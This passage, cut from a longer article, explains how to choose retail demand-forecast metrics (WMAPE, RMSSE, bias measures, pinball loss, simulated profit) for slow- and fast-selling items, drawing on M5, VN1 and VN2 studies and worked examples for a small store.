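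| MFB | 0% | 0% | −9.1% | −50% |

Measured in revenue, the zero forecast misses half the store's sales, a more serious bias than it shows in units. It still has the best item WMAPE, because weighting errors by price doesn't stop absolute error from rewarding forecasts of the median. A finance team should use the revenue columns and a warehouse the unit columns, but neither should use item WMAPE to choose a forecast for slow items.

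## Do better scores bring more revenue or profit?

Better scores often bring more profit, but not reliably, and weighting the errors by revenue doesn't fix this. Suppose the example store misjudges one week's demand for item B by 4 units. At a price of 20, a revenue-weighted metric counts an error of 80 in either direction, but the store's actual loss varies. If the store pays 4 for a unit, running 4 units short loses it 4 × 16 = 64 in margin. A surplus of 4 units loses 16 if they spoil, and almost nothing if they keep until the next sale. If the shelf still holds 4 units from an earlier week, forecasting too few may cost nothing.

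A revenue weight, like those in WRMSSE, includes price but leaves out margin, waste, stock already held and the direction of the error. To measure profit, a team has to work out what the store would have ordered and what it would then have earned.

### Stocking one slow item

Suppose item B spoils at the end of each week, sells at 20 and costs 4, and the store has to choose each week's stock before it knows demand. As before, customers want 4 units in week 1 and none in the next three weeks. With 4 units a week, the store buys 16 units for 64, sells 4 of them for 80 and earns 16. With 1 unit a week, it buys 4 for 16, sells one for 20 and earns 4. With no stock, it earns nothing. The table scores each quantity as if it were a forecast:

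| Stock per week | WMAPE | RMSSE | Revenue | Profit if a unit costs 4 | Profit if a unit costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300% | 1.22 | 80 | **16** | −16 |
| 1 | 150% | **0.61** | 20 | 4 | −4 |
| 0 | **100%** | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At a cost of 4, the most profitable quantity has the worst score on both metrics. At a cost of 6, the profit ranking reverses and matches the WMAPE ranking exactly. Forecasts and sales are the same in both cases, so no metric that uses only those two can rank the quantities correctly by profit at both costs.

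Revenue is no better a guide, because it is highest with 4 units in both cases, even though those sales lose money at a cost of 6.

The mean forecast of 1 unit a week is still a correct forecast of average demand, but ordering that amount is a mistake. To decide how much to order, a store also needs to know how much demand varies around the average and what it costs to have too much or too little stock.

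### The profit-maximising quantile

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The solution comes from looking at one extra unit at a time. With p for the price, c for the cost and D for demand, the store pays c for the q-th unit whatever happens, and receives p only if demand reaches q. On average the unit pays for itself if

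p × P(D ≥ q) > c

P(D ≥ q) is 1 − P(D < q), so this is the same as

P(D < q) < (p − c) ÷ p

The store should add units until its stock covers all demand in at least a share (p − c) ÷ p of weeks, which is the profit-maximising quantile. For item B at a cost of 4, the quantile is 16 ÷ 20 = 80%. Item B has no demand in 75% of weeks, which is less than 80%, so the store should stock 4 units. At a cost of 6 the quantile is 70%, so the store should stock none. The answer changes at a cost of 5, where every quantity from 0 to 4 breaks even.

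The formula also works when leftovers are worth something. If the store loses u on each unit short and o on each unit left over, the quantile is u ÷ (u + o). If the store pays 6 for a unit but can sell leftovers for 2, u is 14 and o is 4. The quantile rises to 78%, and stocking 4 units a week earns 8 instead of losing 16. If the item kept indefinitely and cost 4 to buy and 0.2 a week to store, the quantile would be 16 ÷ 16.2, or 99%. Retailers therefore often need to forecast a high quantile of demand, well above both the median and the mean.

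### Pinball loss is profit in disguise

Pinball loss scores a forecast of a quantile. For the quantile τ, with F for the forecast and A for actual demand, it is

τ × (A − F) if the forecast is too low

(1 − τ) × (F − A) if the forecast is too high

With τ = 0.8, each unit short adds 0.8 and each unit over adds 0.2. Multiplied by the price of 20, these weights become 16 and 4, the lost margin and the cost of a spoiled unit. Price times pinball loss is therefore the gap between the store's profit and what it would have earned by knowing demand in advance, which is 64 over the four weeks:

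| Stock per week | Total pinball loss (τ = 0.8) | × price of 20 | Profit (64 minus the loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 48 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 60 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 64 | 0 |

The same loss can be written with two more familiar metrics. The MAE is the average shortage plus the average surplus, and the mean error is the average surplus minus the average shortage. If the store orders exactly what it forecasts and nothing carries over to the next week, the average loss per period is

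(u + o) ÷ 2 × MAE − (u − o) ÷ 2 × mean error

For item B at a cost of 4, this is 10 × MAE − 6 × mean error. Stocking 4 units gives 10 × 3 − 6 × 3 = 12 a week, or 48 in total, as in the table. MAE ranks forecasts by profit only if a shortage and a surplus cost the same. For an item that spoils, this happens when the purchase cost is half the selling price. Otherwise bias matters too, and if shortages cost more than surpluses, a forecast that is somewhat too high can earn more than an unbiased one.

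### How often does a better forecast pay?

Real stores hold stock from week to week and buy in packs, so many forecast improvements never reach the shelf. Robette (2024), in *Forecasting Fallacy Exposed*, measured how many, using about 130 sets of forecasts that the M5 organisers had published. The competition had no costs or orders, so Robette added plausible margins, pack sizes, service targets and a weekly order that arrives after three days. In more than 9.4 million simulated cases, a lower MAPE had these effects:

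| Effect of the more accurate forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No change in the result | 80% |
| Better financial result | 12.6% |
| Worse financial result | 7.3% |

Pack sizes explain part of the first row, because reducing an error from 4.4 to 4.3 units will rarely change an order for an item that comes in twelves. When better accuracy did make a difference, it made the financial result worse more than a third of the time. But the gains were larger than the losses, at $8,376 against $3,251, so better forecasts paid off overall. The results were similar for MAE, MSE, RMSE and WMAPE, and no metric tracked financial results clearly better than the others.

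Some of the 7.3% is probably bad luck. M5 forecasts cover 28 days, or about four weekly orders, and a good decision can easily lose money in that time. Suppose item B sold at random in one week out of four on average, and stocking 4 units each week at a cost of 4 per unit was the right choice. In roughly one 28-day test in three, the item would not sell at all and the store would lose 64.

How much accuracy matters depends heavily on the assumed costs. In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) also simulated stock decisions on M5 data. Their stores ordered enough at each review to bring stock up to a target (an order-up-to policy) and incurred costs for holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as, or more than, lost sales. When lost sales cost more, the best method for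 the store might not be the most accurate one, especially for intermittent items with short lead times and frequent reviews.

One possible reason follows from the loss formula. When shortages and surpluses cost the same per unit, the loss depends only on the MAE, and the further apart the two costs are, the more it depends on the mean error. For most retailers, a shortage costs more than a surplus, because the margin on a lost sale usually exceeds the cost of keeping a unit for another week. Fresh food with a thin margin is an exception.

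### Accuracy is a better guide for fast sellers

The link between accuracy and stock results is strongest for products that sell steadily. In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019) tested 11 methods on 334 monthly industry series from the M3 forecasting competition, using an order-up-to simulation. They tried lead times of 1 to 12 months and service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. Their inventory score gives equal weight to the cost of holding stock, the variation in order size, and how often stock ran out.

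Rank correlations with the inventory score, calculated from their results, are 0.83 for symmetric MAPE, 0.78 for MASE and −0.06 for MPE. Both accuracy metrics therefore ranked the methods much as the inventory score did, while MPE, the bias metric, was almost unrelated to it. This is weak evidence against tracking bias, because MPE measures bias poorly and the methods hardly differed, all forecasting between 2.5% and 3.7% too high.

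The naive forecast was a large exception. Its MASE was slightly better than that of Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend (0.945 against 0.961), but its inventory score was 60% worse because the forecast changes so much from month to month. Under an order-up-to policy, each order replaces last month's demand and adds any change in the forecast for the whole lead time. With a 12-month lead time, a rise of 10 units in one month's sales raises the naive forecast by 10 units in each of the next 12 months, so the order rises by 130 units. MAPA, the method with the best inventory score, averages forecasts made from monthly, quarterly and longer totals. The variance of its forecast changes was about an eighth of the naive forecast's.

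Accuracy and bias metrics don't measure this instability, which can be expensive for a warehouse or a supplier. The size of the effect depends on how heavily the score weights order swings, although Petropoulos and colleagues found that moderate changes in the weights barely altered the ranking. They put no price on a lost sale because customers in their simulation wait for the next delivery, which supermarket customers usually don't do.

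### Bias tends to cost more than random error

Random forecast errors partly cancel out as long as stock stays usable, but a persistent bias builds up surplus stock or uses up the safety stock. Several studies have found that bias is more expensive than random error, though they measure different costs.

Sanders and Graman (2009), in *Quantifying costs of forecast errors*, simulated a labour-intensive warehouse using cost data from a case study. They varied both the bias and the standard deviation of the forecast errors, and found that bias had a considerably greater effect on cost. Costs were highest when a forecast had both a large bias and large random errors. A small bias in the cheaper direction reduced costs, but costs rose quickly once the bias passed the best level, and could end up higher than with no bias.

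Item B behaves the same way. At a cost of 4, stocking 4 units earns more than stocking the unbiased amount of 1 unit (16 against 4). But stocking 5 units earns nothing, and stocking 6 loses 16. A manager who knows only that shortages are expensive could easily add too many units.

*Improving warehouse labour efficiency by intentional forecast bias* (2018), a case study of a consumer electronics warehouse, also argues for a deliberate bias and uses the relationship between bias and labour productivity to choose its size. Both studies are mainly about staffing a warehouse, so the bias they find best is unlikely to suit stock ordering.

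*Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on stock. The study used 173 weeks of sales of 229 household and hygiene products from a British manufacturer, with the last 52 weeks kept for testing. It compared two ways of choosing the settings for simple exponential smoothing. The first minimised squared error on past sales. The second simulated inventory on past sales and chose the settings that brought the share of periods without a stock-out closest to a target.

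| Lead time and service target | Change in error over the lead time | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks, 90% | +9% | −32% |
| 3 weeks, 99% | +16% | −62% |
| 5 weeks, 90% | +3% | −26% |
| 5 weeks, 99% | +9% | −53% |

The settings from the simulation made the forecasts less accurate but much less biased. In the test year they also came closer to the service targets and gave a better trade-off between stock held and sales lost. A team would have chosen the right version by comparing absolute mean error, but not by comparing RMSE. Kourentzes and colleagues didn't convert the results into money, so the profit from the change is unknown.

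In a simulation of promotional sales, Waller (2019, *Topics in Retail Forecasting*) found that correcting a bias in a common type of promotion model reduced holding costs but also slightly reduced service. Stock savings tended to be largest where the correction removed the most bias. Whether such a correction raises profit depends on the cost of a lost sale.

### When the ordering rule picks the winner

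Three simulations from 2026 rank forecasting methods by financial results, and the ordering rule or cost formula each one assumes needs careful checking.

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven methods on one food department in Walmart's Californian stores, using the last 28 days of M5 data. Each day the store orders exactly the forecast. A unit left over costs 1, and a unit short costs 2, 5 or 10. The loss formula applies directly, so the published costs also reveal each method's bias, which the MFB column gives:

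| Method | RMSE | MAE | MFB | Cost, shortage = 2 | Cost, shortage = 5 | Cost, shortage = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | **2.207** | **1.243** | +1% | **1.858** | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN (neural network) | 2.260 | 1.293 | +6% | 1.888 | **3.674** | **6.652** |
| Gradient boosting | 2.296 | 1.293 | +1% | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| Naive | 2.909 | 1.505 | 0% | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

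The LSTM is the most accurate method on both MAE and RMSE, but it is the cheapest only when a shortage costs 2. The temporal CNN becomes cheaper than the LSTM at a shortage cost of about 3.5. The temporal CNN and gradient boosting have the same MAE, so the whole cost difference between them comes from the CNN's higher forecasts. Across all seven methods, RMSE tracks cost a little better than MAE does, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.81 at a shortage cost of 5.

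Marik and colleagues attribute the CNN's advantage to more robust learning, but its 6% over-forecast is enough to explain it. With a shortage cost of 5, the best order is the 83% quantile of demand, which for most items is well above a forecast of the average. Even the CNN's orders met only 63% of demand. Adding a safety margin would have improved any method's results and might have changed the ranking.

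In *Hierarchical Demand Forecasting at Walmart*, Rohan compared two ways of forecasting weekly sales for about 3,300 combinations of store and department. Forecasting each department directly had an RMSE of $2,987 and a simulated cost of $6.32 million. Splitting a store forecast by past shares had an RMSE of $4,498 (51% higher) and a simulated cost of $8.09 million (28% higher). But the cost formula includes a charge for every unit by which sales exceed the forecast, and none for a forecast that is too high. Holding costs are the same for both methods because safety stock depends on how much sales vary, not on the forecast. A forecast that was always above sales would therefore have had the lowest cost. Other cost assumptions can't reverse the ranking under this formula, though Rohan warns that they could, because only the shortage term differs between the methods.

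The third study, *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026), found almost no link between accuracy and cost. It simulated truck spare parts at four dealers in 48 scenarios, with costs for holding stock, placing orders, rush deliveries, transport and poor service. Spare parts aren't retail goods, but demand for them is similarly intermittent. Croston's method had a 21% higher MAE than XGBoost, a machine-learning method, but a 10% lower total cost. Within a scenario, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE.

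The likely reason is that Fukuhara and colleagues tuned every method to minimise MAE, which for intermittent demand pulls flexible models towards zero, while Croston's method estimates the average. None of their four metrics measures bias, so this explanation remains a guess. They also warn that pooling all the scenarios creates a relationship between error and cost that disappears within each scenario. This is probably because dealers with more trucks have both larger errors and larger costs. A retailer would be misled in the same way by plotting error against cost across items with very different sales volumes.

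### A stock simulation small enough to run

Kolassa (2023), in *Using Simulation to Determine When Forecast Accuracy Matters*, argues that a company can judge the value of accuracy only for the particular decision its forecast supports, and offers a simulation framework for doing so. A basic version fits in a spreadsheet. The rules below follow those of VN2, an inventory competition that ranked teams by cost instead of accuracy, as described by its winner in Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*. For each item and week:

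1. Add the deliveries due this week to the stock on the shelf.
2. Sell whichever is smaller, the stock or the demand. Count any unmet demand as lost.
3. Carry the leftovers into the next week, or write them off if they spoil.
4. Make a forecast from the data available at that point, set a target stock level, and order the difference between the target and the stock expected when the order arrives.
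5. Charge for each unit lost, each unit left over and each unit written off.

VN2 had 599 combinations of store and product, and an order took two full weeks to arrive. A lost sale cost 1 and a leftover unit cost 0.2 a week, so the newsvendor formula gives a quantile of 1 ÷ 1.2 = 83%. Szabłowski's target was

target = F + 0.967 × φ × √F

where F is the forecast for the week of arrival. The 0.967 is the number of standard deviations needed to cover 83% of a normal distribution, and φ adjusts the buffer to the data. Szabłowski chose the φ that gave the lowest total cost in a validation period. With φ = 1, a forecast of 9 units gives a target of about 12.

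This entry's costs totalled 3,763 euros over the competition, 13.2% less than the organisers' benchmark of 4,334. The benchmark used both a simpler forecast and a simpler ordering rule, so we can't credit the saving to the forecast alone.

The ordering rule can easily matter more than the forecast. Suppose item B now keeps indefinitely, costs 4, sells at 20 and takes 0.2 per unit to hold from one week to the next. Each week the store orders enough to start the next week with either one week's or four weeks' forecast demand on the shelf. Orders arrive before the next week begins, the store starts fully stocked, and leftovers keep their value. The four-week profits are:

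| Forecast per week | WMAPE | Profit with one week's cover | Profit with four weeks' cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 150% | 15.4 | **61.6** |
| 2 | 200% | **30.8** | 58.4 |

With one week's cover, doubling the correct forecast doubles the profit, because the error offsets a rule that keeps too little stock. With four weeks' cover, the correct forecast earns the most, and doubling it lowers profit by only 3.2. Changing the rule while keeping the mean forecast adds 46.2 to profit, which is three times what the store earned before.

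A fair comparison therefore gives each forecast its own buffer, chosen on earlier data. Otherwise a forecast can do better in the simulation just because its errors happen to fall in the useful direction. Szabłowski notes that the normal distribution behind the 0.967 also fits slow-selling items poorly. A simple alternative is to collect past errors over the lead time, sort them, and use the one at the required quantile as the buffer. In tests on M5 data, Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues (2021) found in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that relatively simple estimates of this kind gave better inventory results than more sophisticated methods.

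Some companies skip the forecast and train a model to predict the best order directly. In *Integrating Forecasting and Inventory Decisions Using Machine Learning*, Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute tried this at three large Belgian food companies. It cut costs substantially for items with smooth sales but did worse for erratic and lumpy ones, so a retailer with many slow items has good reason to keep forecasting and ordering separate.

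The cost of a shortage is the least certain input to the simulation. Purchase prices and waste are on record, but nobody knows exactly how much a business loses when it disappoints a customer. A team can run the simulation with the shortage cost halved and doubled, and from several starting dates. If the same forecast performs best each time, the exact cost doesn't matter. Otherwise, the team should get a better estimate of the shortage cost before it spends more on forecasting.

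The simulation also needs demand figures, not just recorded sales. In the VN2 data, 10.6% of the weekly records were stock-outs with recorded sales of zero. Szabłowski treated those weeks as missing when training the model. If a team left such zeros in its own test, stock-outs would count as weeks with no demand, and the simulation would favour the forecast that led to the smallest orders.

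## Which small set of metrics should a team adopt?

Most teams need one accuracy metric to choose between forecasts, two bias metrics to detect problems the accuracy metric doesn't show, and one figure in money. The accuracy metric has to suit the decision the forecast supports, so a team should list its decisions before comparing metrics.

### A procedure

1. List the decisions that use the forecast. For each one, note the level of the hierarchy, how far ahead the team has to decide, and the period that the decision covers.
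2. Work out whether each decision needs average demand or a quantile. Budgets and warehouse totals usually need the average, and shelf stock usually needs a high quantile.
3. Choose one accuracy metric to match: a squared-error metric such as RMSSE for the average, or pinball loss for a quantile. WMAPE will do for the average if demand is roughly symmetric.
4. Add MFB at the same levels, and the weighted absolute bias of the items.
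5. Add one measure in money, ideally the profit or cost from a stock simulation.
6. Fix a simple benchmark forecast and score it on the same periods.
7. Before anyone sees the results, write down what the team will do if the metrics disagree.

A buyer who orders eight weeks ahead needs to know how accurate the eight-week-ahead forecast is. A forecast from the week before the sale may be much more accurate, but it comes too late to change the order. IMD's *Flying blind*, a business school article on supply chain planning, warns that the latest demand plan understates the risk when lead times are long.

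The team should also measure error over the period its stock has to cover. If a store orders every Monday and deliveries take three weeks, its stock on hand and on order has to last four weeks, until next Monday's order arrives, so the team should compare four-week totals of forecasts and sales.

Many ordering systems forecast average demand and then add a buffer. R-bloggers warns that MAE and MSE may not be useful for judging inventory forecasts, and in these systems they measure the forecast's error without testing the buffer. The team can use a squared-error metric to choose the forecast of the average, but it should score the forecast plus the buffer with pinball loss.

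### Three examples

| | Grocer with many slow items | Fast-moving drinks range | Finance team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | shelf orders | warehouse deliveries | quarterly budget |
| What to score | item and store, over the 3 days an order covers | item and region, per week, 3 weeks ahead | company revenue per month, 3 months ahead |
| Accuracy | RMSSE | WMAPE | RMSE ÷ average revenue |
| Bias | MFB by category; weighted absolute bias over 6 months | MFB and weighted absolute bias per quarter | MFB in revenue |
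| Money | simulated profit | cost of surpluses and shortages | already in money |
| Benchmark | each item's long-run average | same week last year | same month last year |

The grocer should average the squared scaled errors over all items before taking the square root, and include a zero forecast among the candidates. If the zero forecast has the lowest error, the test period is too short or the metric is wrong.

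For the drinks range, WMAPE is adequate because the mean and median of demand are close, within 1% of each other for Poisson demand of 100 units a week. Promotions can widen that gap, so the team should check whether the forecast with the lowest WMAPE also has the lowest RMSE and an MFB near zero. If so, using WMAPE does no harm, and everybody in the planning meeting will understand it.

The finance team can ignore item metrics, because errors that cancel between items don't affect its total. But it has to score forecasts in money, not units. The topped-up forecast for the example store, which gives item A 44 units a week and the slow items none, has an MFB of 0% in units but −45% in revenue, where it predicts 352 against actual sales of 640. A company total also provides only twelve monthly figures a year, so the team will need several past years to compare two methods.

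### The metrics side by side

| Metric | Rewards | Main failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMAPE | the median; accuracy on high-volume items | favours zero for slow items | fast sellers with symmetric demand |
| MASE | the median; each item counts equally | favours zero for slow items | comparing methods on non-intermittent series |
| RMSSE | the mean | sensitive to outliers; barely separates forecasts for very slow items | choosing forecasts of average demand |
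| WRMSSE | the mean, at every level | a few totals dominate the ranking | one forecast that serves many levels |
| MFB | a correct total | opposite biases cancel | routine monitoring at any level |
| Weighted absolute bias | a correct total for each item | chance looks like bias in short tests | finding biases that MFB hides |
| Theil's bias proportion | no constant bias, relative to other error | small for slow items even if the forecast is zero | deciding whether to correct a bias |
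| Pinball loss | a chosen quantile | needs an estimate of shortage and surplus costs | stock levels |
| Simulated profit | good decisions | depends on the ordering rule and assumed costs | final choice between a few candidates |

A team needs at most one of MASE and WMAPE, since both favor forecasts of the median. For a grocer, RMSSE and mean forecast bias (MFB) are the two metrics to start with.

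### One metric, several, or a combined score?

Some forecasters want a single metric that matches the decision, because one forecast can't estimate both the mean and the median. Others recommend using several. In the chapter *Forecasting metrics* of his book, supply chain consultant Nicolas Vandeput writes that a poor choice of metric may promote biased forecasts, overlook critical products, give too much weight to extreme values or focus on the wrong horizon. No single metric prevents all of these problems. In the next chapter, *Choosing the best forecasting KPI*, he recommends a combination that balances simplicity, accuracy, bias and sensitivity to outliers.

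The two positions are compatible if only one metric chooses the forecast and the others serve as checks. A third option is to add accuracy and bias together. Vandeput uses such a score with clients:

score = WMAPE + size of MFB

The 2024 VN1 competition, which Vandeput describes in Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners, also ranked entrants by this measure. More than 250 individuals and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of item and location. The winners scored 46.4%.

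In the example store, the score reverses WMAPE's ranking of the mean and zero forecasts. The mean forecast scores 18.2% + 0% = 18.2%, and the zero forecast scores 13.6% + 9.1% = 22.7%. The table adds the topped-up forecast and a naive forecast that repeats the last training week, which gives 40 units for item A, 4 for item E and none for the rest. RMSSE is the revenue-weighted average across items.

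| Forecast | WMAPE | MFB | Weighted absolute bias | RMSSE | VN1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.66 | 18.2% |
| Zero | 13.6% | −9.1% | 9.1% | 0.71 | 22.7% |
| Naive | 18.2% | 0% | 13.6% | 0.77 | 18.2% |
| Topped-up | 18.2% | 0% | 18.2% | 0.97 | 18.2% |

Three very different forecasts tie on the VN1 score. Two of them leave most or all of the slow items without stock.

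### Does the combined score have a target?

The score adds a metric that rewards forecasts of the median to one that rewards forecasts of the mean, so it seems to have no clear target. Davydenko and Goodwin criticise this pairing.

For a single item with no pattern in its demand, however, no forecast scores better than the mean in a long test. Below the mean, raising the forecast by one unit reduces the bias by one unit and increases the expected absolute error by at most one unit, so the sum can't get worse. Above the mean, each extra unit adds one unit of bias and reduces the expected absolute error by at most one unit, so the sum can't get better. For item B, forecasts of 0, 1 and 2 units a week score 200%, 150% and 300%.

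With several items, the argument fails because MFB is pooled. Only the total then has to be right, and the correction that increases absolute error least is often to add units to a fast seller. Suppose item A's weekly sales were normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. In a long test, the topped-up forecast would score 25.4% and the mean forecast 28.1%. A team that chose by this score would pick the topped-up forecast and never order the slow items.

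Replacing MFB with the weighted absolute bias solves this. The mean forecast now scores best at 18.2%, followed by the zero forecast at 22.7%, the naive forecast at 31.8% and the topped-up forecast at 36.4%. The target for each item is now its own mean, but only if the test is long enough. For a slow item with an independent one-in-four chance of selling 4 units each week, the expected score over four weeks is 213% for the mean forecast and 200% for the zero forecast. The test must run for eight weeks before the mean forecast scores better.

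The combined score also doesn't show how much of the total is WMAPE and how much is bias. A 12-week moving average scored 80.5% in VN1, but its WMAPE could have been anywhere from about 40% to 80%, because the bias can be as large as the WMAPE. The score also weights over-forecasts and under-forecasts equally, although their costs usually differ. Foresight quotes Vandeput calling it "the best compromise I can think of". It is better than WMAPE alone, but a team that has both parts should report them separately.

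### Other ways to combine errors

In *Measuring forecasting performance*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Svetunkov (2016) propose taking the square root of each error. The roots of negative errors are imaginary numbers, so the average has a real part from over-forecasts and an imaginary part from under-forecasts. When the average is plotted as a point, its distance from zero measures accuracy and its angle measures bias. They rescale the angle to a bias coefficient that runs from −1, when every error is negative, to +1, when every error is positive.

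The coefficient has no units and one huge error hardly changes it, which makes it convenient for comparing products or companies. But a value of zero doesn't mean that the total is right, and Kourentzes and colleagues note that its bias differs from that of the mean error. For item B, the mean forecast has errors of −3, +1, +1 and +1, which sum to zero. The average root is 0.75 + 0.43i, an angle of 30 degrees. Since 45 degrees counts as unbiased, the coefficient is +0.33, which suggests a substantial over-forecast. The coefficient would be zero for a forecast of 0.4 units a week, but a store that ordered that amount would meet less than half of its demand.

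Composite scores can also guide model tuning. González and Parada (2025), in *Hierarchical Evaluation Function*, combine MAE, RMSE and R², the share of variance that a model explains. On four datasets, including M5, models tuned on this composite did better on RMSE, RMSSE and total volume than models tuned on MAE alone, which did better on MAE and MASE. This result is expected, since the composite adds squared errors. On a fixed test series, R² ranks models exactly as RMSE does, so the composite counts squared error twice. The comparison with MAE can't show whether tuning on RMSE alone would have worked just as well.

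### Rankings that shift with the horizon

The best forecasting model for next week may not be the best one for next quarter. *An Adaptive Model Selection Framework for Demand Forecasting under Horizon-Induced Degradation* (González and Parada, 2026) introduces AHSIV, a rule that picks a model separately for each series and for each horizon from 1 to 12 periods.

AHSIV first sorts the series by how often they sell and how much their sales vary. For regular series, it keeps every model that no other model beats on both RMSSE and MAE. It then selects the one with the smallest mean error, using a symmetric percentage error to break ties. For intermittent or highly variable series, it uses RMSSE alone.

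They compared AHSIV with two alternatives on 1,354 series from four datasets. One used RMSSE for every series, and the other added up each model's ranks on several metrics. They scored the chosen forecasts by one minus the absolute value of the MFB. AHSIV picked the best model for a given horizon somewhat more often than RMSSE alone, but the overall results did not differ significantly. Adding up ranks did significantly worse on most of the data. A team therefore gains little from the more elaborate rule and has good reason to avoid adding up ranks from a long list of metrics.

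The chosen model changed with the horizon, but part of that change may come from the method. When selecting a model, González and Parada measure the error once on the test data and project it with a formula, typically in proportion to the square root of the horizon, instead of measuring it at each horizon. The formula raises the error only for models whose forecasts look stable, so an erratic model can move up the ranking at long horizons simply because its projected error stays the same.

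The study also provides little evidence about slow items, because it excluded the most intermittent M5 products, and AHSIV and the RMSSE rule are identical by design for the remaining intermittent series. A retailer can avoid the projection by testing forecasts from several starting dates and scoring them at the horizon its buyers use. A retailer that needs three-day forecasts for store orders and three-month forecasts for supplier contracts may well need two different models.

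### When the metrics disagree

Teams that settle conflicts after seeing the scores will tend to favour whichever metric supports the forecast they already like. Kazemzadeh and Naderi ask for a similar discipline in combining models, with a loss that the team declares in advance and weights that it never chooses on the final test data. A short set of rules is enough:

| Disagreement | Rule |
|---|---|
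| Better accuracy, but MFB outside its limit | Correct the bias using earlier data and score again. Adopt the forecast only if it still wins. |
| Better for items, worse for totals | Follow the level that the decision uses. |
| MFB near zero, but high weighted absolute bias | Look for groups of items with opposite biases. |
| Better accuracy, but lower simulated profit | Give each forecast its own buffer and simulate again. Follow profit if the result holds from most starting dates. |
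| The winner changes from one test period to the next | Keep the current forecast. |

Suppose the example store uses the mean forecast and someone proposes switching to the zero forecast because its WMAPE is 4.5 points lower. The zero forecast's MFB of −9.1% triggers the rule in the first row. Correcting each item by its own average error turns the zero forecast back into the mean forecast, so the apparent gain disappears.

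The limit for MFB should allow for chance. If a category's weekly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10% of its sales, the MFB of an unbiased forecast over 13 weeks has a standard error of 10% ÷ √13, or 2.8%. A limit of ±5.5% would then give a false alarm about one time in twenty. For a single slow-selling item, the limit would be too wide to be useful, which is another reason to check such items in groups.

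### Forecast value added

Most companies produce a forecast in stages. Software makes a first version, a planner adjusts it, and a meeting may change it again. Forecast value added is the improvement in accuracy from one stage to the next, starting from the benchmark. A stage that makes the forecast worse wastes the time people spend on it.

This happens often. In the same issue of Foresight, Paul Goodwin describes an analysis of about 147,000 company forecasts in which manual adjustments significantly reduced accuracy, especially when planners adjusted upwards. Goodwin also cites a 2013 study of two consumer goods suppliers, many of whose forecasts were less accurate than naive ones. But at the household goods maker that Davydenko and Fildes studied, adjustments reduced the error by 10%, so a company needs to check its own adjustments.

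That check needs the original forecast and the signed adjustment. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend keeping both so that a later review doesn't attribute a planner's change to the model.

The result depends on the metric. Suppose the example store starts with the naive forecast, its software produces the mean forecast, and a planner then sets the slow items to zero:

| Stage | WMAPE | Value added | RMSSE | Value added |
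|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 18.2% | | 0.77 | |
| Software | 18.2% | 0 | 0.66 | +0.11 |
| Planner | 13.6% | +4.5 points | 0.71 | −0.05 |

The software looks worthless and the planner looks skilled when measured by WMAPE. RMSSE reverses that result, and the RMSSE result is the right one for a store that wants to stock all five items.

The benchmark matters as much as the metrics. In VN1, the winning score was 34.1 points better than the moving average's but only 4.3 points better than the naive forecast's. The forecasts covered January to March, and the moving average still included the high sales at the end of the year. An entry that used only the naive forecast finished twelfth. Vandeput nevertheless advises against naive benchmarks because they are usually too easy to beat. This is true when demand is steady, since the naive forecast's RMSE is then about 41% higher than a correct average's.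 A team could score both a naive forecast and an average, and require a new method to beat the better of the two over a full year.

### Targets for different kinds of items

A single WMAPE target is unfair to slow-selling items, so many companies sort items into classes by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of sales divided by the mean) and set easier targets for the more variable classes.

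Svetunkov (2026) argues in *Five assumptions behind "forecastability"* that such classes mislead. How well a team can forecast an item depends on the available models and data, the horizon, the error measure, and whether the forecast is for a mean or a quantile. The coefficient of variation ignores most of these factors. For example, an item that sells 20 and 60 units in alternate weeks has a coefficient of 50%, although a simple model could predict it perfectly. A team given an easy target for that item would have little reason to look for the pattern. Svetunkov prefers to ask why an item is hard to forecast, since missing promotion data, a poor model and truly random demand call for different responses.

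A target relative to the benchmark avoids much of the problem. For regular items, a team might aim for an RMSE 10% below the benchmark's. For very slow items, it might require only that the forecasts are no worse than the long-run average and have no clear bias across the group, since no forecast can beat that average by 10% where demand is random.

The classes should also stay fixed during the year. Suppose three fast items have WMAPEs of 10%, 12% and 30%, and two slow items have 60% and 70%. Moving the 30% item to the slow class cuts the fast average from 17% to 11% and the slow average from 65% to 53%. Both classes seem to improve without any change in the forecasts.

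### Paying people on a metric

*Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, a book chapter on business forecasting, notes that it is hard to find metrics that motivate the desired behaviour. *Error measures* gives an example in which a forecaster who understands MAPE lowers every software forecast by 10% to improve the score.

Patrick Bower, a supply chain director, calls this kind of gaming a myth in an opinion piece in Foresight. Bower led a review of several businesses about 20 years ago and found that all of them forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure they used. The main cause was optimism in sales and marketing, where few people knew how their company calculated accuracy. Bower found some manipulation, such as keeping a forecast high to delay bad news or protect a marketing budget, but none of it was related to the metric.

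This is one consultant's experience, without published data, but it is a useful warning against blaming every bias on the metric. Metrics can still cause bias, though. Software that selects the model with the lowest WMAPE will choose a biased one if the bias lowers WMAPE. And a planner whose bonus depends on the metric has a much stronger reason to learn the formula than the salespeople Bower describes.

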